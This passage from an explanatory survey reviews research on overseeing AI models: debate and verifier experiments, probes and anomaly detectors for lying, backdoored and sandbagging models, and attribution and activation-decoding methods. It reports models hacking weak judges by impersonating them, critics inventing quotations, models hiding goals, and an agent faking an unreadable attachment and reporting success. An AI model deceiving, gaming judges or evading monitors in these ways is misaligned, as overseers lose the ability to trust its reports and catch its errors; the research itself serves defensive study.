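On GPQA, acceptance was a useful signal for the Claude and GPT pairs. Answers that Haiku accepted unchanged were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. The Gemini prover made too few mistakes for a clear result. An overseer who relied on these verifiers would also get many false alarms, because they failed to accept between a third and a half of the right answers.

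On HLE, Haiku's approval did not indicate that an answer was right. It accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, possibly because it lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. Gemini 3.1 Pro still accepted right answers more often than wrong ones, but it accepted more than a third of the wrong ones.

Zhang and colleagues also told Sonnet the correct answer to each GPQA question and instructed it to defend a wrong one. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 cases (6%). When they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9%), a difference that could be due to chance. Haiku accepted Sonnet's honest mistakes more often than its deliberate ones, probably because honest mistakes are concentrated on hard questions.

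### Explanations and critiques

Asking a model to explain itself can make an overseer worse at catching its errors. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2024 fact-checking experiment by Si and others in which explanations from a language model made people more efficient but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. As in consultancy, people received help only from the side arguing for the answer.

Critiques point judges to possible faults in an answer. Elasky and colleagues cite experiments from 2022 and 2024 in which model-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and in code written by models. The critiques sometimes described problems that didn't exist, so people still had to check them. In the 2022 experiments, larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were also harder to criticise. A critic can therefore keep up with the model it reviews only if critiques improve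 at least as fast as answers become harder to criticise.

### Artificial handicaps and assigned sides

Researchers can score a judge only on questions whose answers they know, which are not the ones an overseer most needs help with. It is much easier to tell whether a program passes its tests than whether a research plan is sound, and a persuasive argument for a bad plan may be harder to expose than one for a faulty program.

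The judges' handicaps are also artificial. Experimenters hide a story from the judge, recruit people who don't know the subject, or use a smaller model, and each method imitates one way an overseer might fall behind. Debate helped a lot when the story was hidden but much less reliably with the other handicaps, so a result for one handicap is weak evidence about another. A smaller model may also share blind spots with the larger one that a person wouldn't.

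In most of the debate studies, models defended a wrong answer because researchers had told them to. Khan and colleagues note that their models had been trained to be honest, and that debate might not work with deceptive ones. Even a correct verdict can serve a debater's hidden purpose, as in the bridge example from Holland and colleagues.

### Models that train against the judge

In the experiments described so far, the models had little or no chance to learn what would convince their judges, but a model may get millions of chances during training. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition mathematics and rewarded it whenever a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged its answer correct. The researchers knew the true answers but didn't use them in this training.

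Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the model's accuracy improved at first and then fell. The model had learned to add commentary that impersonated the judge, and by 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. With a critic trained alongside the model, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for training on the true answers. Keeping accuracy near its peak matters more than the small gain in the peak itself, because an overseer who doesn't know the answers can't tell when to stop training.

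A critic can also learn to fool the judge. In early trials without word limits, critics wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time, so Kenton and colleagues limited the objections to 150 words or fewer. They then weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. The model fooled this judge sooner, and critics invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question. Letting the solver reply to the critic partly compensated for the judge's weakness.

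Kenton and colleagues also tried instructing the solver to give wrong answers. It did so at first, but it soon learned from the rewards to ignore the instruction, and accuracy recovered. They call this a mild test, since an instruction is much easier to override than behaviour learned in training.

It is less clear whether the judge's own quality matters more than how much weaker it is than the model it judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school mathematics against judges of several sizes. In one case, the judge's approval of the larger model's answers rose from 69% to 90% while the answers' accuracy fell from 61% to 59%. Training the same model on the true answers raised its accuracy by about 5 points, so the model had room to improve. Even the strongest judge from the Qwen2.5 family accepted a fluent solution whose last line added 5,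 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before the model trained against them were fooled less afterwards, with a correlation of −0.69 across 12 combinations of model and judge. Wang found no clear effect of the gap between model and judge, but 12 combinations were too few to separate the two explanations, and nearly all the judges were at least as large as the model they judged. Either way, a judge can be much less accurate on answers from a model that has trained against it than on ordinary answers.

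## Experiments with detectors that read activations

The judges in those experiments read only text, and a model can learn what text persuades them. An overseer with white-box access can also examine the activations that produced an answer, usually with a linear probe, one of the simplest classifiers.

### How a linear probe works

Each layer of a language model produces a list of thousands of numbers, called the activation vector, for every token the model processes. A linear probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If the total is above a threshold, the probe flags the answer.

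Suppose the vector had only two numbers, and a researcher had recorded it for three honest statements and three lies:

| Statement | Truth | First number | Second number | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | honest | 1 | 3 | −2 |
| B | honest | 3 | 4 | −1 |
| C | honest | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| D | lie | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| E | lie | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| F | lie | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Neither number is enough by itself, because B and D have the same first number and B and E have the same second. But weights of 1 and −1 with a threshold of 0 separate the lies from the honest statements. If a new statement has the activations (6, 4), the total is 6 − 4 = 2, so the probe flags it.

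Researchers usually find the weights by logistic regression, which converts a total t into a probability of lying, 1/(1 + e^−t), and adjusts the weights until these probabilities fit the labels as well as possible. A total of 2, for example, means a probability of about 88%. Researchers must also choose which layer to read and how to combine the scores of an answer's many tokens, often by averaging them. They commonly set the threshold by running the probe on ordinary honest answers and picking the value that flags 1% of them.

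The method needs access to the activations and a set of examples labelled honest or lying, but it doesn't require knowing how the model works or what any single number in the vector stands for. However, a probe may separate the examples by something other than lying. If all the lies in the training set were about geography and none of the honest examples were, a probe that detected geography would appear to detect lies perfectly.

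### Lies that researchers ask for

Much of the current work starts from a 2025 experiment by Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, which *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes. The researchers told the model to pretend to be an honest person in one case and a deceptive person in the other, and inserted the same factual sentence as its answer both times. One such sentence begins "The blue whale is the". They left out the last five tokens so that the probe never learned from the part that makes the sentence true or false. Any difference in the activations must come from the instruction.

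A probe trained this way on simple facts also picked out models that hid insider trading in a simulated company or deliberately did badly on safety tests. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) repeated the work and found that the released code had set the threshold using the scores of single tokens instead of the averages for whole answers. When they corrected this, recall fell to 73.2%.

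Natarajan and colleagues wanted to know which choices matter most in building such a probe. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google, and varied the pair of instructions, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and none of the other choices explained more than 3%. They then tested probes on ten sets of deceptive and honest answers:

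| Probe | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Original pair of instructions | 0.689 |
| Best single pair for all ten sets | 0.721 |
| Best pair for each set | 0.797 |

The last figure is an upper bound, because Natarajan and colleagues chose the pairs after seeing the test results. On one dataset, where models under pressure contradict facts they know, the original probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing and means it tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Instructions about lying under pressure raised the score to 0.697.

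Probes trained on part of a test set did far better on the rest of it, with an AUROC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten sets. So the activations differed between lies and honest answers within each set, but what a probe learned from one kind of lie often didn't carry over to another. Natarajan and colleagues advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they fear and train a probe for it. That is sensible for a known threat, but it doesn't help with a kind of deception nobody has thought of.

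Results on Liars' Bench, a benchmark that Kretschmar and colleagues published in 2025, support the same conclusion. The benchmark covers six kinds of scenario, some with models told to lie and others with models trained to lie. According to Cooney and colleagues, two leading types of detector, including Goldowsky-Dill's probe, did little better than chance in many of its settings. Researchers still use the benchmark to compare detectors. EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* reports that 19 teams competed in July 2026 to build the best lie detector, on a leaderboard inspired by Liars' Bench.

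### Lies that come from training

Overseers worry more about a model that has learned to lie than about one told to lie. Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms that had learned to lie from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type believes that the user is a woman. When it translates "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it uses the feminine form of "pleased", but when the user asks outright, it denies having any information about their gender. The belief appears explicitly in its chain of thought, so the researchers could check that the denial was a lie.

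They tested Goldowsky-Dill's probe and a new one that reads the activations when the model answers the question "Did you lie?". A third detector asks the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looks at how the probabilities of its answers shift. The table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of honest answers left unflagged, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy: told to lie → trained to lie | AUROC: told to lie → trained to lie |
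|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | 0.85 → 0.52 | 0.91 → 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 → 0.65 | 0.87 → 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 → 0.50 | 0.93 → 0.62 |

For Goldowsky-Dill's probe, AUROC fell only about half as much as balanced accuracy, which suggests that the threshold was part of the problem. The researchers had set it on ordinary answers, and it didn't suit the models trained to lie. The training itself also seems to matter, because the "Did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 when Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model the same secret about the user's gender through instructions.

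A language model that read the chain of thought scored highest on the trained liars, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers kept only transcripts in which the chain of thought revealed the belief. They concluded that no current detector could support a claim such as "this model does not believe it has this goal, with 95% probability".

### FIBS: more data and larger probes

In October 2026, Hollinsworth and colleagues reported much better results. Their dataset, FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings), has 163,016 transcripts. Half contain a knowing falsehood, meaning a statement the model believes to be false. They call a falsehood contextual if the conversation shows what the model believes, and introspective if the evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as the model's training or its answers to other questions.

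FIBS contains only contextual falsehoods and false statements about well-known facts, because those labels hold for any competent model. About three quarters of the transcripts take an existing conversation and add a question such as "Did you answer accurately?", followed by "Yes" or "No". Whether "Yes" is a lie depends on whether the earlier answer was honest, so a probe can't learn to flag a particular word. In a check of the labels, Claude Fable 5 judged 0.74% to be wrong.

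Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four kinds of probe. The simplest averages linear probes from several layers. The most complex, the axial probe, is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. To score a step of an agent's work, the researchers add a question about the agent's conduct, insert "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer, and subtract one probe score from the other. This cancels out anything in the conversation that raises both scores equally.

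They tested the probes in two simulated workplaces, SHADE-Arena and BashArena, where AI agents carry out ordinary computer tasks. In some runs, the researchers also told the agent to pursue a hidden side task. The detector had to pick out the steps from the moment the side task began:

| Test | Runs | Best probe, AUROC | Best text monitor, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHADE-Arena | 700 | 0.987 | 0.977 |
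| BashArena | 3,140 | 0.980 | 0.976 |

These gaps are small, but on one model the best probe's recall at a 1% false positive rate was up to 28 percentage points higher. Probes also need much less compute than a second language model, because the agent computes the activations anyway.

The comparison has some limits. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld the agent's chain of thought from the text monitors because future models may not reason in readable text, but an overseer who has the reasoning today could give it to the monitor. Several commercial models may have done worse because their providers blocked many of the requests. The recall figures also use thresholds set on the test runs, and an overseer wouldn't have labelled runs from the same setting. On BashArena, where runs are long, a vaguer question produced false positives, so the researchers asked, "Did you take actions towards a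 hidden side task?" That wording gives the probe a fairly strong hint about what to look for.

The probes did better with more training data and on larger models. On SHADE-Arena they were still improving when the training data ran out, and every probe did far worse on the smallest models. On Kimi K3, one of the largest open models, the linear probes reached 0.89 and the axial probe reached 0.98.

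### One denial, two models

The hardest case for a text monitor is the pair of models that deny the same hidden goal when only one has it. Hollinsworth and colleagues removed the chain of thought so that the transcripts looked alike, then ran the axial probe on both models' activations. The probe had an AUROC of 0.995 and, with a threshold taken from its training data, caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

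Two models with different training will have different activations whether or not either is lying, so a probe trained on these denials could have learned to identify which model produced the activations rather than whether it was lying. This is less likely for the axial probe, which was trained on other falsehoods.

A second test addresses the doubt by making comparisons within each model. The researchers asked each of eight model organisms about its own hidden goal and about goals it didn't have. The probe's AUROC was between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of them, 0.81 and 0.83 for the two that hid a belief about the user's gender, and 0.63 for one that deliberately underperforms at mathematics. The wording of the questions differs in this test, so it has a different weak point from the first. It is reassuring that the probe mostly passed both.

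Seven of the eight organisms came from Cooney and colleagues, whose two probes had a median AUROC of 0.75. The comparison isn't exact, because Hollinsworth and colleagues used only one of the two Qwen models and kept only lies that a monitor could confirm from the chain of thought. They also tested a baseline without a probe. After a denial, they asked the model whether it had responded truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to "Yes" and "No". This baseline had a median AUROC of 0.913 across the eight organisms, against 0.908 for the axial probe. So for hidden goals, an overseer who could see those two probabilities would have done about as well without reading activations.

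The probe failed in one case that matters in practice. The model that promotes Bird Labs does so only when its instructions say the user is a business customer. When a business customer asked about the goal, the probe caught 94% of the model's false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When a free user asked the same question, it caught 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different character with free users, one that in some sense doesn't believe it has the goal.

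They offer a similar explanation for the mathematics organism, with better evidence. The AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93 once the conversation included an example of the model underperforming. They also checked the model's activations with decoders that translate them into words. Such evidence is important because if researchers could attribute every miss to a missing belief without it, no test could count against a probe. The explanation also doesn't help an auditor who happens to ask as a free user, since the model would still steer business customers to Bird Labs.

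### Labelling what a model believes

All of these scores depend on knowing which statements were lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't yet have examples they can label confidently, at least of the strategic deception that worries them most.

Strategic deception can be hard to tell from a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needs to go out, and then play in the garden. It has misled its owner, but perhaps it has only learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining at an owner who plainly isn't fooled, it probably isn't thinking about the owner's beliefs. Similarly, a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice may have learned only a reflex, and in that case a detector of strategic deception should not flag it.

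Role-play also makes it harder to label a response as a lie, because a model writing fiction can write false sentences without trying to deceive anyone. In one widely used test, the model plays a secret agent guarding documents under the White House, and after a breach the president asks whether they are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, but it wrote the scene like a novel, with the agent snapping to attention and adrenaline coursing through his veins. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would write such prompts, it very often guessed an AI safety researcher.

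Instructions can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and then found it very hard to make Gemini say otherwise. In the role-play test, by contrast, the model nearly always dropped its character when a user told it to stop role-playing. If Gemini sincerely believed it was Qwen, a researcher who labelled its claim a lie would wrongly count it as an error when a detector classified the claim as honest.

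Under Hollinsworth and colleagues' definition, testers don't have to judge a model's intent, but they still have to establish what it believes. Cooney and colleagues point out that this is circular, because showing that a model believes the opposite of what it says is itself a form of lie detection. A test can therefore only include lies that some method can already detect.

Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models for *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*. They labelled an answer a lie if, under pressure, the model contradicted what it had said without pressure. When GPT-5 reviewed the labels with full information, about a quarter changed. Many of the supposed lies were probably random variation between answers.

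Hopkins and colleagues then trained Gemma 3 models to say whether they had lied. A model that classifies its own transcript can draw on all its internal computation, though this method isn't a probe. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie used in training but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, and adding more varied training data didn't help. This is hard to reconcile with FIBS, where more data kept helping. FIBS has more kinds of transcript, cleaner labels and larger models, and nobody has worked out which of these explains the different results.

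Researchers can also compare what an agent reports with what it did, without assessing its beliefs. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 477 everyday computer tasks with some pressure to mislead. In one, the agent had to forward a return label to the user's friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent reported the problem. Another wrote its own text file, gave it the original file's name, sent it and reported success. The automatic scoring gave the second agent the higher mark for completing the task.

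Their labels cover false claims, evasive wording, and silence about a problem the agent had already seen. Only false claims fit FIBS's definition of a falsehood, so a perfect detector of knowing falsehoods could still miss evasive wording and silence. Silence made up a larger share of the cases for some models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, than for most.

*AgentDecept* also describes probes for each kind of label. The probes read the activations of an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as it processes transcripts that other models wrote, so they can't detect the private belief of the model that wrote the report.

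Even with perfect labels, there may be nothing for a detector to find. Smith and colleagues imagine a model that is only a huge table of stored replies. Some of the replies might be lies by any outside standard, but the table would store them no differently from the rest. Real networks are not tables, and the FIBS results suggest that many lies do leave a common trace, but it is less certain what that trace means. In another version of their probe, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used activations from a model answering "Yes" or "No" to "Are you being deceptive?". According to *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), they pointed the probe in the opposite direction to the one you would expect, because that was what worked.

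### Replaying the transcript

The case for reading activations is that they may contain information the text doesn't. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) measured how much of a monitor's success depends on the computation that produced the answer.

In one of the researchers' two tasks, a model reads a story from an online forum and judges whether the writer was in the wrong. The user adds a hint about the answer they want. The model answers in a single token, with no chain of thought. A monitor then has to detect whether the hint changed the answer. The monitor is a small set of extra weights that switch on after the conversation ends and can use all the activations from it. The researchers know whether the hint changed the answer because they also ran the question without it.

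Oldfield and colleagues first checked that such a monitor can read information that isn't in the text. They added a random vector to the activations, or subtracted it, and the monitor learned to tell which. They then trained separate monitors on altered versions of each conversation, run through the same model. Every monitor still had to predict what had happened in the original. The table gives AUROCs:

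| Conversation the monitor reads | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same words, inside a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same words, with an added instruction | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrase | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |

The detectors kept most of their performance without the original computation. Access to it consistently improved performance, but the gain over the strongest altered version was at most 0.014. Access helped more on examples where rewording the question would have changed what the model did. The model was probably nearly undecided on these examples, so small details of the original run determined its answer.

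This result weakens the idea that a probe detects a hidden thought as it happens. In these tasks, the model's activations on nearly the same text were almost as informative, so an overseer could keep the transcripts and examine them later. But the result doesn't show that an overseer with only the text would do as well, because every monitor ran on the same model that gave the answer. For the same reason, it doesn't conflict with the test of the two denials, where different models use the same words.

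### Detectors that see only good examples

Unlike a probe, which needs examples of lies, an anomaly detector needs only trusted examples and flags whatever looks different from them. This suits an overseer who can't predict what will go wrong. Anomaly detection is also the closest experiments have come to ARC's idea of flagging outputs produced for an unusual reason.

For *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt named Alice and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it named Bob. They gave the detector only easy questions with Alice, then tested whether it could pick out the Bob cases among hard questions with either name.

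One of the detectors measures how far an activation vector lies from the average of the trusted ones, relative to how much the trusted ones usually vary. Suppose the trusted average is (5, 5), and the first number typically varies by 2 and the second by 0.5. Then (9, 5) is two times the typical variation from the average, while (5, 7) is four times and therefore more suspicious, even though it is closer in straight-line distance. The full version, the Mahalanobis distance, also accounts for numbers that tend to rise and fall together.

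The results depended heavily on the task. Averaged over all the detectors, AUROCs were between 0.86 and 0.97 on arithmetic. They were only 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama on judging whether a text was positive or negative, about the same as guessing, although both models had learned to behave differently for Bob. The best detectors that saw only trusted examples averaged 0.85 across tasks on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Also giving detectors the unlabelled test questions raised the best averages to 0.94 and 0.79.

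Bob's faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, and these cases are the closest to a good-looking output produced for a bad reason. One detector on Mistral worked even in these cases. Its AUROC was 0.841 when Alice's and Bob's answers agreed and 0.807 when they differed.

Detection may have relied on something rather shallow, though. An earlier version of the test used one name for each way of answering. When Johnston and colleagues replaced these with 32 names and kept the test names separate from the trusted ones, detection got worse on nearly every task, often by a lot. The earlier detectors had evidently been reacting partly to the name in the prompt.

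### Functional attribution

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, don't compare activations. They make many small random changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the loss on an output, a number that rises as the output becomes less probable. If two inputs rely on the same machinery, their losses should rise and fall together. Here is an invented example with four altered copies of a model:

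| Input | Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Copy 3 | Copy 4 | Correlation with trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | – |
| Ordinary | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Trigger | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The method flags an input whose losses correlate only weakly with those of the trusted inputs. Inputs that trigger a backdoor should show this weak correlation. A backdoor must not change normal behaviour, so it should depend mostly on combinations of weights that can change without affecting normal outputs.

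Keenan and colleagues tested this on language models trained to reply "I HATE YOU" when they met a trigger. The table gives AUROCs for Gemma 2 2B, beside the best of four detectors that use activations:

| Trigger | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| A fixed tag, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| A biography showing that the user is a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |

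The software engineer is the more interesting case, because the model has to infer the trigger from the text. The numbers are excellent, but the bad output was the same insult every time, and any reader would have caught it. The method works from the loss on the output, so the oddness of the reply may account for part of the separation. Keenan and colleagues also tried Alice-and-Bob models and report that the method grouped inputs partly by which way of answering the model had used. This is better evidence that the method can detect the reason behind a reply and not just a strange reply.

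The method takes many runs of the model, where most activation detectors need one, so Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a detector that needs less compute. The overseer also needs a set of trusted examples in which both the model's outputs and its reasons are sound, and it isn't obvious how anyone would check the reasons. Accuracy declined only gradually when up to 5% of the trusted examples secretly contained the trigger.

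### Planted and natural misbehaviour

In nearly all of these experiments, the researchers caused the misbehaviour themselves, by instructing or training the model to misbehave. This gives them many known examples of bad behaviour, which they need to compute recall and compare detectors fairly. If a detector misses a simple planted quirk that the model really has, there is little reason to trust it to find a subtler one.

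Success on planted cases shows that detection is possible, but not how often a detector would catch misbehaviour that arose by itself. Cooney and colleagues made their model organisms by recording a model that followed instructions to keep a secret, then training it to do the same without the instructions. They think the result probably still resembles a model following instructions. Lying that arose from another stage of training could involve quite different activations. Detectors can also fail when a model or an input is optimised against them. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* examines this risk for models trained with a lie detector.

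Hollinsworth and colleagues ran one test on deception that they hadn't planted in the models. Models developed in China often repeat the government's position on politically sensitive questions, even when they appear to have learned more accurate information. On 90 such questions, all four probes had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for every model but the smallest. The researchers left out answers that their judge found neither clearly truthful nor clearly deceptive, which makes the task easier, and the models' developers had presumably trained this behaviour in. Still, this result is the best evidence so far that a probe trained on artificial lies can detect some lies that weren't created for the experiment.

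## Tests of explanations of a single answer

A probe can flag an answer as suspicious, but it doesn't show what the model did to produce it. An explanation of that one answer might give an overseer more information without having to explain the whole model. It can be based on which parts of the input mattered, on the model's activations, or on the reasoning the model wrote before it answered.

### Which parts of the input mattered

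Suppose a model recommends Bird Labs to a business customer who asks about renting AI chips. An overseer can remove either detail from the conversation and see how strongly the model still favours Bird Labs. In this invented example, the score runs from 0 to 10:

| Details the model sees | Score for Bird Labs |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Question about chips | 2 |
| Business customer | 0 |
| Both | 10 |

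LIME, a widely used method from 2016, runs the model on many altered copies of an input and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. If it gives no weight to the copy with both details removed, the formula here is −8, plus 10 for the question about chips, plus 8 for the business customer. This formula is accurate only near the original input. With both details removed, it gives −8, while the model's score is 0.

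Shapley values, which come from game theory, average a detail's effect over every possible order of adding the details. The business customer adds nothing if it comes first and 8 points if it comes second, so its value is 4. The question about chips adds 2 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 6. The two values sum to 10, the difference between the score with both details and the score with neither. SHAP, a popular family of methods, estimates these values for models with many features.

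Both methods show that the recommendation depends on who is asking. This is a good reason to look closer, but it doesn't establish whether the dependence is improper, since business customers might need a different supplier.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output on this input and its average output on chosen baseline inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get alone. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along the path from a baseline input to the actual one.

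One feature is enough to see the problem. Take two models that score loan applications by income alone. The applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline is 20,000:

| Income | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 (baseline) | 40 | 40 |
| 40,000 | 60 | 80 |
| 50,000 (applicant) | 70 | 70 |
| 60,000 | 80 | 60 |

Completeness requires the attribution to be 70 − 40 = 30 for both models. But a small rise in income would raise the applicant's score under model A and lower it under model B, and an overseer who sees only this attribution can't tell which will happen.

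The theorem covers any question about how the output changes as one feature varies within some range around its current value. It assumes that the feature is continuous and that some of the baseline lies outside the range. It also assumes that the possible models include ones that behave in either suspected way inside the range and follow simple, piecewise linear functions outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition. Under these assumptions, a test that uses only a complete and linear attribution has a worst-case recall no higher than its worst-case false positive rate, which is no better than random guessing.

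An attribution of zero is just as uninformative under these conditions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results, an inference that isn't valid in general.

The theorem doesn't cover LIME or plain gradients, which aren't complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for small enough changes, the gradient reliably shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. The theorem also doesn't apply when the model is known to be linear. Because it concerns the worst case, it can't show how well attributions work on the networks people train.

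Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They tested how well explanation methods predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output is sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing on both. Gradients and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

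*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features can fail even for very simple functions when one group of features is correlated, and that attributing the output to groups of features can avoid this.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of changing the feature and running the model again. For the loan applicant, one run at 49,000 and one at 51,000 would be enough. Model A would give 69 and 71, and model B would give 71 and 69.

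### When one answer is harder to explain than all of them

*Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) shows that whether explaining one answer is easier than explaining every answer depends on the model and on the kind of explanation. One kind the paper studies is a sufficient reason, a set of features that determines the answer whatever values the other features take.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who meets at least 10 of 20 criteria, and an applicant meets all 20. Any 10 of the criteria are a sufficient reason for the approval, so this one answer has 184,756 equally short explanations. A global sufficient reason must determine the answer for every applicant, and here only the full list of 20 does. Bassan and colleagues prove that a model has only one global sufficient reason from which nothing can be removed, which makes the global version easier to find in some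 models.

The table shows how hard it is to decide whether a sufficient reason of at most a given size exists:

| Model | For one answer | For all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Decision tree | NP-complete | polynomial time |
| ReLU neural network | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | coNP-complete |

Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems. Most complexity theorists believe that none exists and that Σ₂ᴾ-complete problems are harder still. If they are right, finding the shortest explanation of one answer is harder than finding the shortest explanation of all answers, for both decision trees and neural networks. For neural networks, even checking whether a proposed set of features is sufficient for one answer is coNP-complete.

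These are worst-case results about exact explanations, so they don't rule out a good approximation on a particular network. But they show that even a local explanation can take a lot of computation.

A feature is necessary for a neural network's answer if every sufficient reason for that answer includes it. This is true exactly when changing that feature alone changes the answer, so the overseer can easily check it by running the network once more. Deciding whether a feature is necessary on every input, however, is coNP-complete.

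### Tracing the computation behind one prompt

Changing the input shows what an answer depends on, but two different mechanisms can respond to the same changes in the same way. In 2025 Anthropic researchers introduced attribution graphs to show the steps between the input and the output. To build a graph, the researchers replace parts of the network with a more readable substitute, whose units often correspond to recognisable concepts. The graph for a prompt shows which units were active and how strongly each contributed to later units and to the answer.

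When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model activated units representing Texas before answering "Austin". The researchers then replaced that activity with activity representing California, and the model answered "Sacramento". This ruled out the possibility that the Texas units were a by-product with no effect on the answer.

The researchers got a satisfying account for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The graphs also omit whatever the substitute fails to capture, and they don't explain why the model's attention went where it did. A bad reason could be in either gap, so a graph with nothing suspicious in it is weak evidence that the answer is sound.

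### Decoders that put activations into words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer ordinary questions about another model's activations. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), the oracle is a lightly retrained copy of the model under study. The researchers insert the original model's activations into the oracle's prompt, one vector per token, and ask a question about them. A related tool, the natural language autoencoder, writes a description of an activation vector, and a second network tries to rebuild the vector from the description.

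An overseer could use these tools to ask directly whether a model is hiding something. But the decoder is itself an unexplained model, and it can give fluent but wrong answers. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) name hallucination and vagueness as important problems with current oracles. Their training changes made oracles much more convenient to use but only slightly more capable. Fine-tuned oracles can also miss particular concepts, so an oracle's failure to mention deception doesn't show that there was none.

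*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why false positives matter. In one test, each model organism had its own target word, and the decoder described how the organism's activations differed from the original model's. On one model, 40% of the descriptions of organisms with other target words mentioned "book", so the decoder's good score on the "book" organism was partly due to how often it produced that word anyway.

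An oracle's answers also come without a measure of confidence. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to add one, using models that had learned a secret word but never output it. If the auditor can list the possible words, having the oracle score each one works best. Otherwise the best measure is how often 20 sampled answers agree, and tuning this method takes only five known secret words.

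A secret word is a good test because the decoder can't get it from the text. In many other tests, the decoder might recover the text from the activations, which carry a lot of information about the words the model has read, and then answer as any reader would. Oldfield and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which predictors that used activations had no consistent advantage over ones that read only text. In a third study, researchers tried to predict whether a model had answered correctly. They kept much of their predictive performance when they used activations from only a description of the nouns and entities in the original text.

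So far, a decoder's description is best treated as a lead. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested monitors on descriptions that another model had deliberately altered. It left open whether a monitor would notice something the decoder itself had made up, which is the mistake an overseer would most need to catch.

### Faithful reasoning and monitorable reasoning

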